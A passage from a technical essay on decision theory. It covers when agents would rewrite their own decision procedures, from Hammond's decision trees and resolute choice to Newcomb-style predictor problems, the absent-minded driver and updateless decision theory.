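The theorem is stricter about ties than the results on self-modification discussed earlier. Suppose an agent regards outcomes A and B as equally good and takes whichever is listed first. It takes A from the list (A, B) and B from the list (B, A), so it has opposed free directions. In some appointments it will choose a candidate that behaves differently from itself. It loses nothing by its own standards when it does this, but it is still unstable in the theorem's sense.

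For the converse, a candidate that acts like a maximising leader has the highest expected utility in every scenario, and therefore on average over the scenarios, as in the earlier sum over observations. If another candidate ties on the first utility function, the same argument applies to the second. This averaging works only if the scenario probabilities are the same for every candidate. If a candidate's character affected which scenario arose, for instance because somebody had predicted its choices, even a maximiser might appoint someone unlike itself.

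### Hammond's decision trees

An older argument reaches much the same conclusion without referring to successors. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, considered how an agent behaves in every finite decision tree, a diagram in which choices and chance events branch off one another. He required that, from any point in a tree onwards, the agent do what it would do if it had started there. He also required that the final lotteries it chooses depend only on which ones the tree makes available, regardless of the order of the branches.

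The Allais agent can't meet both. In one tree, it chooses immediately between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. In the other, it first has an 11% chance of getting to choose between the sure million and the gamble. Both trees offer the same final lotteries. In the first tree, the agent takes the 10% chance of $5 million. In the second, if it treats the later choice as it would a fresh one, it takes the million, which gives it an 11% chance of $1 million overall.

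*Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond 2022) restates the result in terms of regret. A consequence is regrettable in Hammond's sense if it results from a mistake the agent could have recognised beforehand, rather than from bad luck. An agent can avoid such consequences in every tree if and only if its preferences are complete and transitive, satisfy independence, and obey a version of the *sure-thing principle*, the counterpart of independence for events without specified probabilities. Hammond must also assume continuity to exclude agents like the courier who puts safety before any amount of money.

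He takes his example of a regrettable mistake from the statistician Leonard Savage, who at first shared Allais's preferences and then decided they were an error. Savage compared himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio for another $93.85 because the difference looks trifling next to the total. If he already owned the car, he would never pay that much for a radio.

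Hammond's result is more general than the succession theorem because it doesn't assume that the agent knows the probability of every event. The succession theorem shows more directly why an agent would want to change itself. Both arguments assume that an agent facing the same options must make the same choice, regardless of how it came to face them.

### Agents that take their history into account

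An agent can violate independence and still carry out its plans if it drops that assumption. *On The Independence Axiom* argues that Hammond's two demands imply independence, but that an agent can avoid exploitation without meeting both.

Suppose the Allais agent owns a ticket that pays $1 million if an event with probability 11% occurs. The agent pays $1,000 to exchange this for a ticket that gives it the gamble instead. If the event occurs, it then prefers the sure million and pays another $1,000 to change back, so it has spent $2,000 to end up with the prize it would have had anyway.

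A sophisticated chooser, which foresees what it will do, turns down the first exchange. But it would pay to have its later self bound to the gamble, even though it could take the gamble for nothing when the time came. The philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed this out in reply to the essay, which had originally claimed that sophisticated choosers can't be exploited.

In his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, Edward McClennen defended a different response, called *resolute choice*. A resolute agent evaluates the whole tree at the start, picks the plan it likes best, and carries it out without reconsidering. The resolute version of the Allais agent gambles if the choice comes up after an 89% risk of getting nothing, and it takes the million if it faces the choice from the beginning. It doesn't want to create a successor that acts differently or to lock in its choice ahead of time.

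Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, gives a reason why past risks might matter. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, quote him as arguing that a risk which did not materialise is gone in the sense that the agent has "borne" it, not in the sense that it has become irrelevant. In a familiar example, a parent with one car and two children would rather toss a coin than give the car to either child outright. After the coin lands, she gives the car to the winner. If her choice depended only on the options in front of her, she would toss the coin again, because the options are the same as before.

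The first axiom of the succession theorem rules out all these agents. They can still follow a single policy, because an observation includes memory. Any agent that ranks whole policies and then sticks to the one it ranks highest has no reason to change itself, whether or not it ranks them by expected utility. The requirement to maximise expected utility comes from stability together with the rule that only the current options matter.

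An agent could also be stable because it follows a rule of always appointing a candidate like itself. The Allais agent might follow such a rule even though it prefers the prospects the bold candidate offers. Consequentialism rules this out as well, because the leader sees only lotteries and can't tell which one belongs to the candidate that resembles it.

Resolute choice has its own difficulties. If the agent is offered the million after the 89% risk has passed, it may want to take it, and would then have to act against its present preference. If it doesn't want to, its preferences must depend on things that might have happened but didn't, as Machina proposes, and it has to remember those things. A successor that inherited its tastes but not its records would take the million. It also isn't clear how far back the agent should go when asking what it would have planned. If someone unexpectedly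 offers it the million, it could reason that such offers are rare and that it would have planned to gamble had it thought of the possibility last year.

### Limiting the influence of the past

Gul and Lantto look for a compromise between ignoring the past and letting it affect everything. They assume that the agent ranks complete strategies by a continuous preference over final lotteries that ranks better prizes higher. They add a condition called *weak consequentialism*. If one of the lotteries the agent liked best at the start is still available at some later point, and everything else available there was also available at the start, then that lottery must still be among the best choices. The agent has no reason for disappointment or elation, because it can still choose a lottery it liked best and has no new options.

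The Allais agent can satisfy weak consequentialism. At the start, it could get either an 11% chance of $1 million or a 10% chance of $5 million. It could not get a sure $1 million, so weak consequentialism doesn't restrict what it chooses when that option later becomes available.

Gul and Lantto prove that the condition is equivalent to *betweenness*, which says that an agent indifferent between two lotteries is also indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two. Betweenness is weaker than independence. Betweenness is also equivalent to a condition that makes planning easier. Suppose one optimal plan is to drive to work in rain and cycle in sunshine, and another is to take the bus in rain and walk in sunshine. Then driving in rain and walking in sunshine must also be optimal, so the commuter can choose how to travel in each kind of weather separately.

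Suppose an agent values nothing, $1 million and $5 million at 0, 0.87 and 1. It doubles the weight on the probability of getting nothing, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

| Lottery | Value to this agent |
|---|---|
| $1 million for sure | 0.870 |
| 10/11 chance of $5 million | 0.833 |
| 11% chance of $1 million | 0.0506 |
| 10% chance of $5 million | 0.0526 |

It makes both of Allais's choices and satisfies betweenness. The parent with the car violates betweenness, since she prefers the mixture to either of its parts. Gul and Lantto think that cases like hers depend on fairness in handing out something indivisible, and that they may matter less for a theory of rational choice under uncertainty.

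### What counts as an outcome

Another defence of the Allais agent is that its choices don't violate independence. Getting nothing after turning down a sure million is more painful than just getting nothing, so perhaps it is a different outcome. If that outcome is worth −1, the gamble is worth 10/11 − 1/11, or about 0.82, which is less than the 0.87 for the sure million. With no sure million to turn down, a 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.10 and an 11% chance of $1 million only 0.0957. So an expected-utility maximiser can make both choices.

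*On The Independence Axiom* objects that this move can explain away any violation. Here, though, the new description changes which successor the agent appoints. An agent that minds its successor's disappointment as much as its own values the bold successor at 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09 and the cautious one at 0.0957. It therefore appoints the cautious one, which acts as the agent itself would, whereas the original Allais agent appoints the bold one.

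The redescription creates a problem for the theorem. In appointment B, the proof uses a scenario in which every action gives the same lottery. If that lottery includes "nothing after turning down a sure million", the scenario is impossible, because no action in it turns anything down. *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* raises this difficulty for sequential arguments in general. If outcomes include everything an agent cares about, they may include facts about its past choices, and then the same outcome can't appear at different places in a decision tree. The post suggests a narrower argument, which would first show that an agent who cares only about money should maximise expected utility, and then infer that the same rule probably holds for everyone because it is the simplest one that gives the right answer for this agent. That would make expected utility maximisation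 a plausible general rule without proving that it is the only one.

The set of outcomes must also be finite. The proof relies on the separation theorem for finite-dimensional spaces, so it doesn't cover agents whose utility has no upper limit or who must compare infinite populations.

### The pressure to become a maximiser

Most agents never literally appoint a successor, and few will meet the combination of scenarios that exposes their instability. In *Closest stable alternative preferences*, Armstrong allows for this by claiming only that an agent that isn't an expected-utility maximiser is under pressure to change itself into something that behaves like one. The pressure consists of losses like the $2,000 above. Its strength depends on how often the agent is exposed to them, ranging from none for an agent that makes one decision in its life to a great deal for one that makes trillions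 of related decisions.

Armstrong describes two ways an agent with unlimited resources could respond. It could keep its preferences but record its past decisions, and choose differently whenever following its preferences would complete a losing sequence. Or it could make an "ultra choice" among all possible maps from inputs to outputs and then follow the chosen map, much as a resolute agent would. An agent with limited memory can do neither perfectly, but it might instead condense its record of decisions into a utility function compatible with them.

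Making many decisions can have a similar effect even if nobody is trying to exploit the agent. Suppose an agent judges each option by its median result. It prefers $1 to a 40% chance of $5, because the gamble's median result is zero. Now suppose it expects 1,000 such choices and compares policies for all of them. Always taking the dollar yields $1,000, while always gambling has a median result of about $2,000. The agent would therefore program itself to gamble, as a maximiser of expected money does. *On The Independence Axiom* discusses a 2009 post in which Armstrong proved a more general result of this kind for many independent gambles of limited variance.

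The essay objects that this works only for gains that add up. Suppose a bet multiplies the agent's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Each round increases expected wealth by 5%, but after 100 rounds the median agent has about 0.5% of its original wealth left. An agent that cares about the median would refuse the bet and act more as if it maximised the expected logarithm of its wealth. The essay regards agents that aim for long-run growth as stable violators of independence, since they seem to use a logarithmic utility function for gains that multiply and a linear one for gains that add. This example is unconvincing because an agent that always maximises the expected logarithm of its final wealth does nearly the same, as the logarithm is almost a straight line when the bets are small compared with its wealth.

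Even if an agent does turn into a maximiser, its original preferences may not determine which utility function it ends up with. The agent that counts the probability of nothing twice illustrates this. Gul and Lantto show that, within any one problem, an agent satisfying betweenness acts like an expected-utility maximiser whose utility function depends on the problem. If the best available lottery has value $V$ to this agent, the corresponding function gives 0 to nothing, 1 to $5 million, and

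$$\frac{0.87+V}{1+V}$$

to $1 million. Suppose it adopts this function permanently. If it does so when it faces the choice between the sure million and the gamble outright, $V$ is 0.87 and the million is worth 0.93. If it does so when it has only an 11% chance of getting to choose, $V$ is about 0.053 and the million is worth 0.88. The dividing line is 10/11, or about 0.91, so the first agent will always take the sure million over the gamble and the second will always gamble. Both are now stable, and neither would agree to become the other.

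Armstrong reports that *satisficers*, agents that accept anything above some threshold, like the courier who was content with 4.5, are similarly unconstrained and could converge to very different kinds of behaviour. He also found that an agent that nearly maximises the expectation of one utility function might turn into an exact maximiser of another. He therefore suggests asking what any unstable design would turn into, whether the result would keep the properties that made the design attractive, and whether one could build the result directly.

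## Predictors, commitments and forgetting

Even an agent with one utility function and properly updated beliefs can have a reason to change its own decision procedure if its response to an observation affects more than what follows that observation. In most known examples, somebody predicts the response and acts on the prediction. In a few, the agent forgets what it has already done.

Suppose an agent is thinking of changing its response at observation $o$ from $a$ to $a'$. Its beforehand value changes by

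$$\Delta V=P(o)\,\big[U(a'\mid o)-U(a\mid o)\big]+S.$$

The first term, the *direct effect*, is what the agent gains or loses on the occasions when it observes $o$, given how often its present policy leads there. The *side effect* $S$ covers everything else. A CDT agent that chooses after the observation considers only the difference in brackets. It loses nothing by ignoring $S$ when $S$ is zero, as with the courier and her forecast. When $S$ is large enough to give the sum the opposite sign from the direct effect, the agent would give up some utility beforehand to lock in a response that it will reject after observing $o$.

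### Bargains with a predictor

In *counterfactual mugging*, which Vladimir Nesov posed in 2009, an infallible predictor tosses a fair coin. In the version that Demski and colleagues use, the predictor asks the agent for $10 if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. If each dollar counts as one unit of utility, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = 45, and the policy of refusing is worth 0. But once the coin has landed heads, paying costs $10 and brings nothing, so CDT and EDT agents both refuse. Before the toss, either agent would spend up to $45 to ensure that it would pay on heads.

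In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give the predictor an accuracy of 99%. Agents who take only the opaque box then average 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000, and agents who take both average 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = $11,000. The contents of the boxes are fixed before the agent chooses. If the opaque box is full with probability $x$, taking both boxes is worth $1{,}000{,}000x+1{,}000$ and taking only the opaque box is worth $1{,}000{,}000x$, so a CDT agent takes both for any $x$. An EDT agent takes only the opaque box, because doing so is good evidence that the box is full.

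Derek Parfit's hitchhiker is dying in the desert. A motorist offers to drive her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The motorist can't enforce this but detects lies with 99% accuracy, and the hitchhiker values her rescue at $1,000,000. If she would pay, her expected loss is 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990. If she wouldn't pay but says she would, it is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000. Once in the city she is safe either way, so CDT and EDT agents both keep the money. Like Strotz's sophisticated chooser, they know in advance what they will do, so they can't honestly promise to pay.

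The table splits each total into its two parts, starting from the response that a CDT agent would give.

| Problem | Change of response | Direct effect | Side effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging | refuse → pay | −5 | +50 | +45 |
| Newcomb's problem | two boxes → one | −1,000 | +980,000 | +979,000 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | refuse → pay | −10 | +979,020 | +979,010 |

These results don't require an infallible predictor. With these payoffs, leaving the $1,000 behind is the better policy in Newcomb's problem if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. In the mugging, the predictor has to be right more than 55% of the time.

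The hitchhiker who pays has received something, whereas the agent that pays on heads has received nothing and never will. But people's intuitions don't closely follow the expected-utility calculation. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a variant of Newcomb's problem, due to Gary Drescher, in which both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the second only if he expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind when it sees both boxes full. This is the hitchhiker's problem with money in place of rescue, yet many who would pay the motorist would also take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the difference comes from the framing, or from a feeling of owing the motorist something. If the hitchhiker cares about the debt for its own sake, it belongs in her utility function, and she may pay without having to bind herself.

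### Paying to make the news better

EDT agents can also want to bind themselves when CDT agents don't. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe an investor who thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the investor perfectly finds out whether the scandal is real. She then sends the investor a message asking for $100 million, but only if either there is no scandal and the investor will pay, or there is a scandal and the investor won't. The message explains all this.

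An EDT investor that receives the message reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, while if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million, so it pays. An investor with this policy gets the message whenever there is no scandal, and its expected loss is 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million. An investor that would refuse has an expected loss of 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million. The EDT investor would therefore spend up to $99.6 million beforehand to make itself refuse.

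A CDT investor refuses to pay even without binding itself, because paying can't undo a scandal. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent goes wrong because it ignores an effect of its policy. The EDT investor's mistake is different: it treats something as an advantage of paying even though paying doesn't help cause it.

### A driver who loses count

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes the paradox of the absent-minded driver. A man in a bar is planning his drive home. To get home he has to take the second exit from the motorway, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he passes both he will spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he comes to one he can't remember whether he has already passed another. Nobody predicts his choice, and his preferences never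 change. The problem doesn't require a faulty memory either, because the "driver" could be an organisation that has to send one simple instruction to agents in different places.

Both exits give him the same observation. If he always does the same thing there, he gets either 0 or 1, but he can do better by leaving it to chance. Let $p$ be his probability of driving on at each exit. The plan is then worth

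$$4p(1-p)+p^2=4p-3p^2,$$

which is highest at $p=2/3$, where it equals 4/3.

Now he comes to an exit. On this plan he always meets the first exit and meets the second two times in three, so the probability that he is at the first is 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. He asks which $p$ would be best from here on:

$$0.6\,(4p-3p^2)+0.4\,(4-3p).$$

If this is the first exit, he still faces both exits. If it is the second, he gets 4 by turning off and 1 by driving on. The best choice is $p=1/3$, which appears to be worth 1.8, against 1.6 for his original plan. Yet a driver who uses 1/3 at every exit averages only 1. In the bar, he would sacrifice up to 1/3 of a unit to stop himself from reconsidering.

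Further reasoning doesn't solve his problem. If he adopts 1/3, he becomes more likely to turn off early, so his probability of being at the first exit should rise to 0.75, and the best $p$ for that belief is 1/2. If he keeps revising in this way, $p$ converges to 4/9, which has an expected value of about 1.19.

The driver's mistake is to apply the new $p$ to this exit and any later one but keep the old $p$ for any exit he has already passed. If he is going to change his mind at exits, he would have changed it at the first one too, and would then have been less likely to reach the second. Accounting for this gives $4p-3p^2$ again, which is highest at $p = 2/3$. Alternatively, he can change only what he does at this exit and keep $p = 2/3$ at the other. Driving on is then worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, and turning off is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so he gains nothing by departing from the plan. Piccione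 and Rubinstein prove more generally that the best plan is consistent if the driver at each exit is a separate self who controls only his own turn.

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry reply that planning and acting do involve different considerations, but that careful analysis reveals no paradox. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, answer that they wanted to expose a major weakness in the usual model of imperfect recall. The calculations support Aumann and his colleagues on whether planning and acting conflict, since both consistent ways of calculating agree with the plan. But an agent that did the mixed calculation at every exit would lose by it, and would be right to want a lock.

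### What a CDT agent turns itself into

Suppose a CDT agent expects to play a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In the version Soares and Fallenstein use, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Before it is copied, the agent can rewrite itself as a program that cooperates. The copy will inherit the change, so the agent expects to get 2 instead of 1 and rewrites itself.

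If it misses this chance and gets another just after the copying, it declines, because it can no longer causally influence the other program's choice. Whatever the probability $p$ that the other cooperates, cooperating is worth $2p$ and defecting $2p+1$. The agent's preferences and the game ahead of it haven't changed. It ignores the fact that its copy is reasoning the same way and will reach the same conclusion.

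Soares and Fallenstein conclude that, at any time $t$, a CDT agent would rewrite itself to choose from then on whatever would have been best given the causal relations at $t$. The successor cooperates when the rewrite can still influence the prediction, but continues to treat earlier predictions as fixed.

Newcomb's problem shows why the agent prefers this odd mixture. Suppose the predictor works from a scan of the agent's code, and write $x$ for the probability that a predictor who scanned the code before the rewrite has filled the box. The agent evaluates three possible successors as follows:

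| Successor | Scan after the rewrite | Scan before the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CDT agent | $11,000 | $1{,}000{,}000x+1{,}000$ |
| Always takes one box | $990,000 | $1{,}000{,}000x$ |
| Takes one box only if the scan came after the rewrite | $990,000 | $1{,}000{,}000x+1{,}000$ |

The last successor is at least as good as the others in both columns. But a predictor with the old scan can also foresee the rewrite, so he will usually leave the box empty, and $x$ will be about 0.01. The successor therefore averages $11,000 with an old scan, while an agent that took one box from the beginning would average $990,000.

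In Soares and Fallenstein's "retro blackmail", the same weakness costs an agent $100 million. A researcher obtains the agent's original code. She can release a virus that will cost her and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays her $100 million, and she will release it only if she is confident that the agent will pay. The agent learns of this and has time to rewrite itself before she decides. If it were an agent that would now resolve to refuse, she would foresee that from the original code and not release the virus. But a CDT agent believes it can no longer affect her prediction. It concludes that refusing would only increase its loss from $100 million to $150 million, so it remains willing to pay. If it were certain of being blackmailed, it would even pay up to $49 million to stop anyone from removing that willingness.

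A CDT agent that can rewrite itself therefore doesn't repair every fault that an outsider would find in CDT. How much this matters depends on who has information about the agent from before the rewrite. Hardly anyone has a detailed model of a person from before she made a resolution, but it is easy to keep an old copy of a program.

The agent also cares about only some correlations. Yudkowsky and Soares compare Newcomb's problem with an imaginary world in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Before the prediction, a CDT agent willingly binds itself to taking one box, because the predictor responds to what the agent is like. It declines to bind itself not to smoke, because that would deprive it of a pleasure without affecting the lesion.

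### Which observations to ignore

An agent that pays on heads acts as if it hadn't seen the coin. It would be foolish to ignore every observation, though, and a variant of the mugging from Demski and colleagues helps show which ones the agent should ignore. In this variant, the coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand, and the predictor shows the agent some trial flips before the toss that counts.

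Suppose first that when the coin lands tails, the predictor asks what the agent would have done on heads *after the same trial flips*. If the probability of heads given those flips is $q$, paying is worth $100(1-q)-10q$ dollars on average. This is positive when $q$ is below 10/11, so the agent should estimate $q$ from the trial flips and pay or refuse accordingly. After ten heads in ten flips, $q$ is 11/12 and paying would lose 83 cents on average, so the agent should refuse.

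Now suppose that on tails the predictor pays out with a probability equal to the agent's total probability of paying, over all the trial flips it might have seen. The agent had a 1/11 chance of seeing ten heads in a row. Including "pay after ten heads" in its policy therefore adds 1/11 to its chance of the $100 whenever the coin lands tails, even if the actual trial flips were different. This is worth 0.5 × 1/11 × 100 = $4.55. The agent pays $10 only if the trial flips and the final toss are all heads, which has a probability of 1/12, so the expected cost is 83 cents. The agent should pay, and by the same calculation it should pay after any other set of trial flips.

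Demski and colleagues conclude that the agent should use a piece of evidence exactly when the predictor also takes it into account in imagining alternatives. In terms of the formula above, an agent can respond freely to an observation as long as its response has no side effect elsewhere. Even when there is a side effect, the agent doesn't need to avoid the observation, since it sees the ten heads and pays anyway.

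*Logical Counterfactuals Consistent Under Self-Modification* (Demski, posting as abramdemski, 2015) extends the idea to facts that an agent works out for itself. Sandy and a predictor bet on digits of π so remote that neither can guess them. If she is equally likely to win $12 or lose $10, each bet is worth $1 to her on average. The predictor can't make her pay, and offers a bet only if he foresees that she will pay if she loses. After a long computation, Sandy may find that she has lost. Since it was never mathematically possible for her to win, she may now ignore the case where she wins when she evaluates the policy of paying, and refuse to pay. If so, the predictor will foresee this and won't offer her any bets. To avoid this, she could treat the results of calculations like observations and decide beforehand how to respond to each, including those that will turn out to be impossible.

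He argues that a CDT agent would rewrite itself to reason like this. That is compatible with how a CDT agent behaves under retro blackmail, because Sandy can change herself before the predictor examines her. The argument is informal, and abramdemski raises two objections to it himself: he hasn't specified how Sandy makes decisions, and the predictor's own way of imagining what she would do may be imposed on her.

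### Does self-replacement count against a theory?

Yudkowsky and Soares think that the correct theory of rational choice would endorse its own use, and that CDT therefore can't be it. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. An agent that follows CDT and expects to face Newcomb's problem would replace CDT with another procedure if it could.
2. Newcomb's problem is fair, because the predictor responds to what the agent will choose and not to how it decides.
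3. If the followers of a theory would replace it for the sake of a fair problem, the theory is not the correct account of rational choice.
4. Therefore CDT is not the correct account.

The calculations above show that CDT agents would replace their decision procedure, and defenders of CDT accept this. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Simon Burgess and James Joyce both accept it and regard this kind of inconsistency over time as rational.

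There is more disagreement about whether the problem is fair. Joyce's standard defence is that the predictor rewards irrationality. Some problems could do this. For example, a predictor might pay anyone who follows "alphabetical decision theory", which takes whichever action comes first in the alphabet. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that Newcomb's predictor is different, because an agent only has to predictably take one box to get the money. They are right under the definition of fairness used so far, but this doesn't answer Joyce's complaint. A billionaire who paid everyone he expected to burn a $10 note would also be running a fair scheme, and it would still be an open question whether burning the note was rational once he had paid.

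The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that a correct theory wouldn't lead to its own replacement. An example in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) suggests a direct objection. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. It is rational for him to take the drug, even though he then acts irrationally. A CDT agent can describe its rewrite in the same way. It judges that installing a disposition to take one box would cause the predictor to fill the box. It also judges that taking one box later would cause nothing except the loss of $1,000. These judgements don't contradict each other, because they concern different acts at different times.

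David Gauthier took the opposite view of dispositions and acts. Soares and Fallenstein credit him with advocating, in 1994, that agents decide by choosing among whole policies. Yudkowsky and Soares argue similarly that if it's rational to bind oneself to an act, it's rational to act as though one had. Binding oneself takes foresight and often means giving something up, and an agent that behaves as it would have bound itself to behave gets the benefit without doing either. They put most weight on results, arguing that everybody can agree it would be good news to hear that a beloved daughter follows their theory, because she will end up with more of what she wants.

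Parfit's man would agree that he does better for having taken the drug, so a disposition's good results don't show that the acts it leads to are rational. William MacAskill gives an extreme example. An agent must take one of two boxes, and can see that the left one contains a bomb. The right one is safe but costs $100. A predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, would have put the bomb there only if he expected the agent to take the right box. Even if the agent values its life at a trillion dollars, a policy of taking the left box costs it a trillionth of a dollar on average, so it would have bound itself to that policy in advance. Following the policy after seeing the bomb means burning to death to save $100. People who find this absurd will distinguish the best policy from the rational act, while those who accept it will say that the agent was extremely unlucky and that nearly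 every agent with its policy saves the money.

Part of the dispute is about which decision procedures to call "rational". Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to reserve the word for procedures that the best theory endorses. Both sides recommend the same rewrite before the prediction and agree on how much each sort of agent earns. They still disagree about what the agent should do when the prediction was made before it could bind itself, as with an old scan.

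The argument is also stronger as an objection to CDT than as support for a rival theory. EDT fails the same test in the mugging and the hitchhiker's problem, while an agent that takes both boxes can easily pass it if it also has a rule never to replace its procedure. So endorsing its own use can be at most one of several requirements a theory must meet. Demski and colleagues put the point more cautiously, saying that a theory that recommends switching to another is "in some sense inconsistent".

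### Who is to blame when an agent can't bind itself

Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defended the standard theory in 2004 with a case that involves no predictor. Satan has cut a delicious apple into infinitely many slices. Eve may eat as many as she likes, but she will be expelled from Eden if she eats infinitely many. Eating one more slice can never turn a finite number into an infinite one, so she does better to eat each slice, and she ends up expelled. If she could settle the whole plan at once, she would choose to stop somewhere. They argue that a decision rule isn't at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents that can't bind themselves.

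Christopher Meacham replied in 2010 that this principle has surprising consequences in other debates and suggested rejecting it. He proposed instead that an agent should do what it would have bound itself to do. The principle excuses the hitchhiker whom the motorist leaves in the desert, since she would have been rescued if she could have bound herself to pay. It can also excuse the CDT agent that gives in to retro blackmail, because the agent couldn't bind itself before the researcher obtained its code. But the agent didn't exist before its code did, so no ability to bind itself would have been enough, and a defence that covers this case will cover almost any loss.

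Brian Hedden's 2015 work on options supports the standard theory with a different argument. He argues that an agent's options at a given moment are only the decisions it can make at that moment. A series of acts spread over time is not an option, so an agent can choose correctly every time and still produce a series that it would have rejected as a whole. By the time the hitchhiker is in the city, she has already been rescued, so her options are to pay or to keep the money, and "be rescued and pay" is not one of them.

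This explains how each choice can be faultless, but it doesn't show that an agent able to edit its own code would keep its decision procedure. Such an agent can settle now what it will do later, so the plan becomes an option in Hedden's sense. Whether or not its original procedure counts as defective, the agent will rewrite it to follow the plan whenever the benefits of doing so outweigh the drawbacks.

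### When control over the plan leaves the agent worse off

Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, adapts an example of Arif Ahmed's to show that some CDT agents do worse if they can fix their whole plan in advance. The example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the transparent box is empty and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take one box. The agent may take one box, take two, or toss a coin to decide. The predictor foresees which of these options the agent will choose, but not how the coin will land. Before learning what is in the opaque box, the agent must also bet on whether the prediction matched the number of boxes it took. Betting on a match wins $25 or loses $75, and betting on a mismatch wins $75 or loses $25.

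| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet on a match | 125 | −75 |
| One box, bet against | 75 | 75 |
| Two boxes, bet on a match | 25 | 25 |
| Two boxes, bet against | 175 | −25 |
| Toss, bet on a match | 75 | −25 |
| Toss, bet against | 125 | 25 |

Schwarz considers a form of CDT under which an agent may choose an option only if it still looks best when the agent supposes that it will choose it. If several options pass this test, the agent picks the one with the best prospects. Suppose such an agent has to choose a whole plan. If it settles on taking one box and betting on a match, it can be sure that the predictor expected one box, and then taking two boxes and betting against a match would be worth 175 instead of 125. It can't settle on that plan either, because the predictor would have foreseen two boxes. The only plan that passes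 is the toss with a bet against a match. The box is then as likely to be full as empty, so this plan is worth 75.

If the agent makes the two choices separately, it can settle on one box in the first stage. In the second stage it is sure the prediction was right, bets on a match, and ends up with $125. If it can fix the whole plan at once, it ends up with $50 less.

Whatever the box contains, the plan with the toss does at least as well as the separate choices. Both yield 125 if the box is full, but if it is empty the plan yields 25 and the separate choices yield −75. Control over the plan lets the agent get a better result in the situation it is in, but it is also evidence that the predictor has put it in a worse situation. A more permissive CDT, which allows any option that passes the test even when another would be better, lets the agent carry out the plan with the toss step by step. Schwarz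 proves that, apart from some odd cases, every conflict between plan and action in the stricter theory has this source.

The conflict can also take its familiar form. A reader of Schwarz's post describes three boxes, A, B and C. The agent picks one and may then pay $60 to exchange it for the next in the cycle. A predictor has put nothing in the box he expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the next one, and a bill for $100 in the one after that. If the agent is $x$ sure that it will keep its box, keeping it is worth $100x-100$ and exchanging it is worth $100x-60$, so a CDT agent always pays for the exchange. The predictor expected this, so the new box is empty, and the agent would have saved $60 by binding itself to keep its first choice. Schwarz replies that much depends on whether the predictor can foresee how an undecided agent will pick its first box. If he can't, Schwarz says, the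 agent should keep that box.

### Deciding too early

Martín Soto argues that choosing a whole policy by one's prior can also go badly. An agent that lets its actions depend more on what it learns about others can respond to them better, but it may be easier to exploit. No rule independent of the agent's beliefs determines how much it should respond, so it has to decide by its prior, before it has learned much. Agents with different priors may then commit to conflicting policies.

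Suppose two agents are dividing $10. Each names a share, and if the shares add up to more than $10, neither gets anything. Each agent is 90% sure that the other will settle for $2 against anyone committed to demanding $8, and will demand $8 against anyone else. It assigns the remaining 10% to the other demanding $8 whatever it does. Being willing to settle for $2 is then worth $2, and committing to $8 is worth 0.9 × $8 = $7.20. Both agents commit to $8, so both get nothing. If either had thought the chance of the other settling for $2 was below 25%, it would have been willing to settle for $2 itself.

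Yudkowsky objected to the suggestion that such agents are afraid of information. He said an updateless agent learns by reacting to news as its past self would have wanted in that case, so it never needs to stay ignorant. Soto agreed but said his own argument doesn't depend on ignorance. In the example, each agent can watch the other demand $8 and understand exactly what is about to happen. It still holds out, because holding out is the best response to that demand according to its prior. Both agents end up with no money, and neither wants to rewrite itself.

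## Theorems on updateless agents that leave themselves unchanged

Soto's two agents keep judging by their priors after they learn more. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, makes this a general rule. An agent that follows UDT already does what it would have bound itself to do, so it should have no reason to bind itself. Demski and colleagues knew of no published proof of this when they set out to prove it. Their proofs depend on which of two versions of UDT the agent follows and on what it believes about its own other choices.

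### One response or the whole policy

In the first version, UDT 1.0, the agent chooses its response to one observation at a time:

$$\pi^*(o)=\arg\max_{a}\;E\big[u\mid \pi^*(o)=a\big].$$

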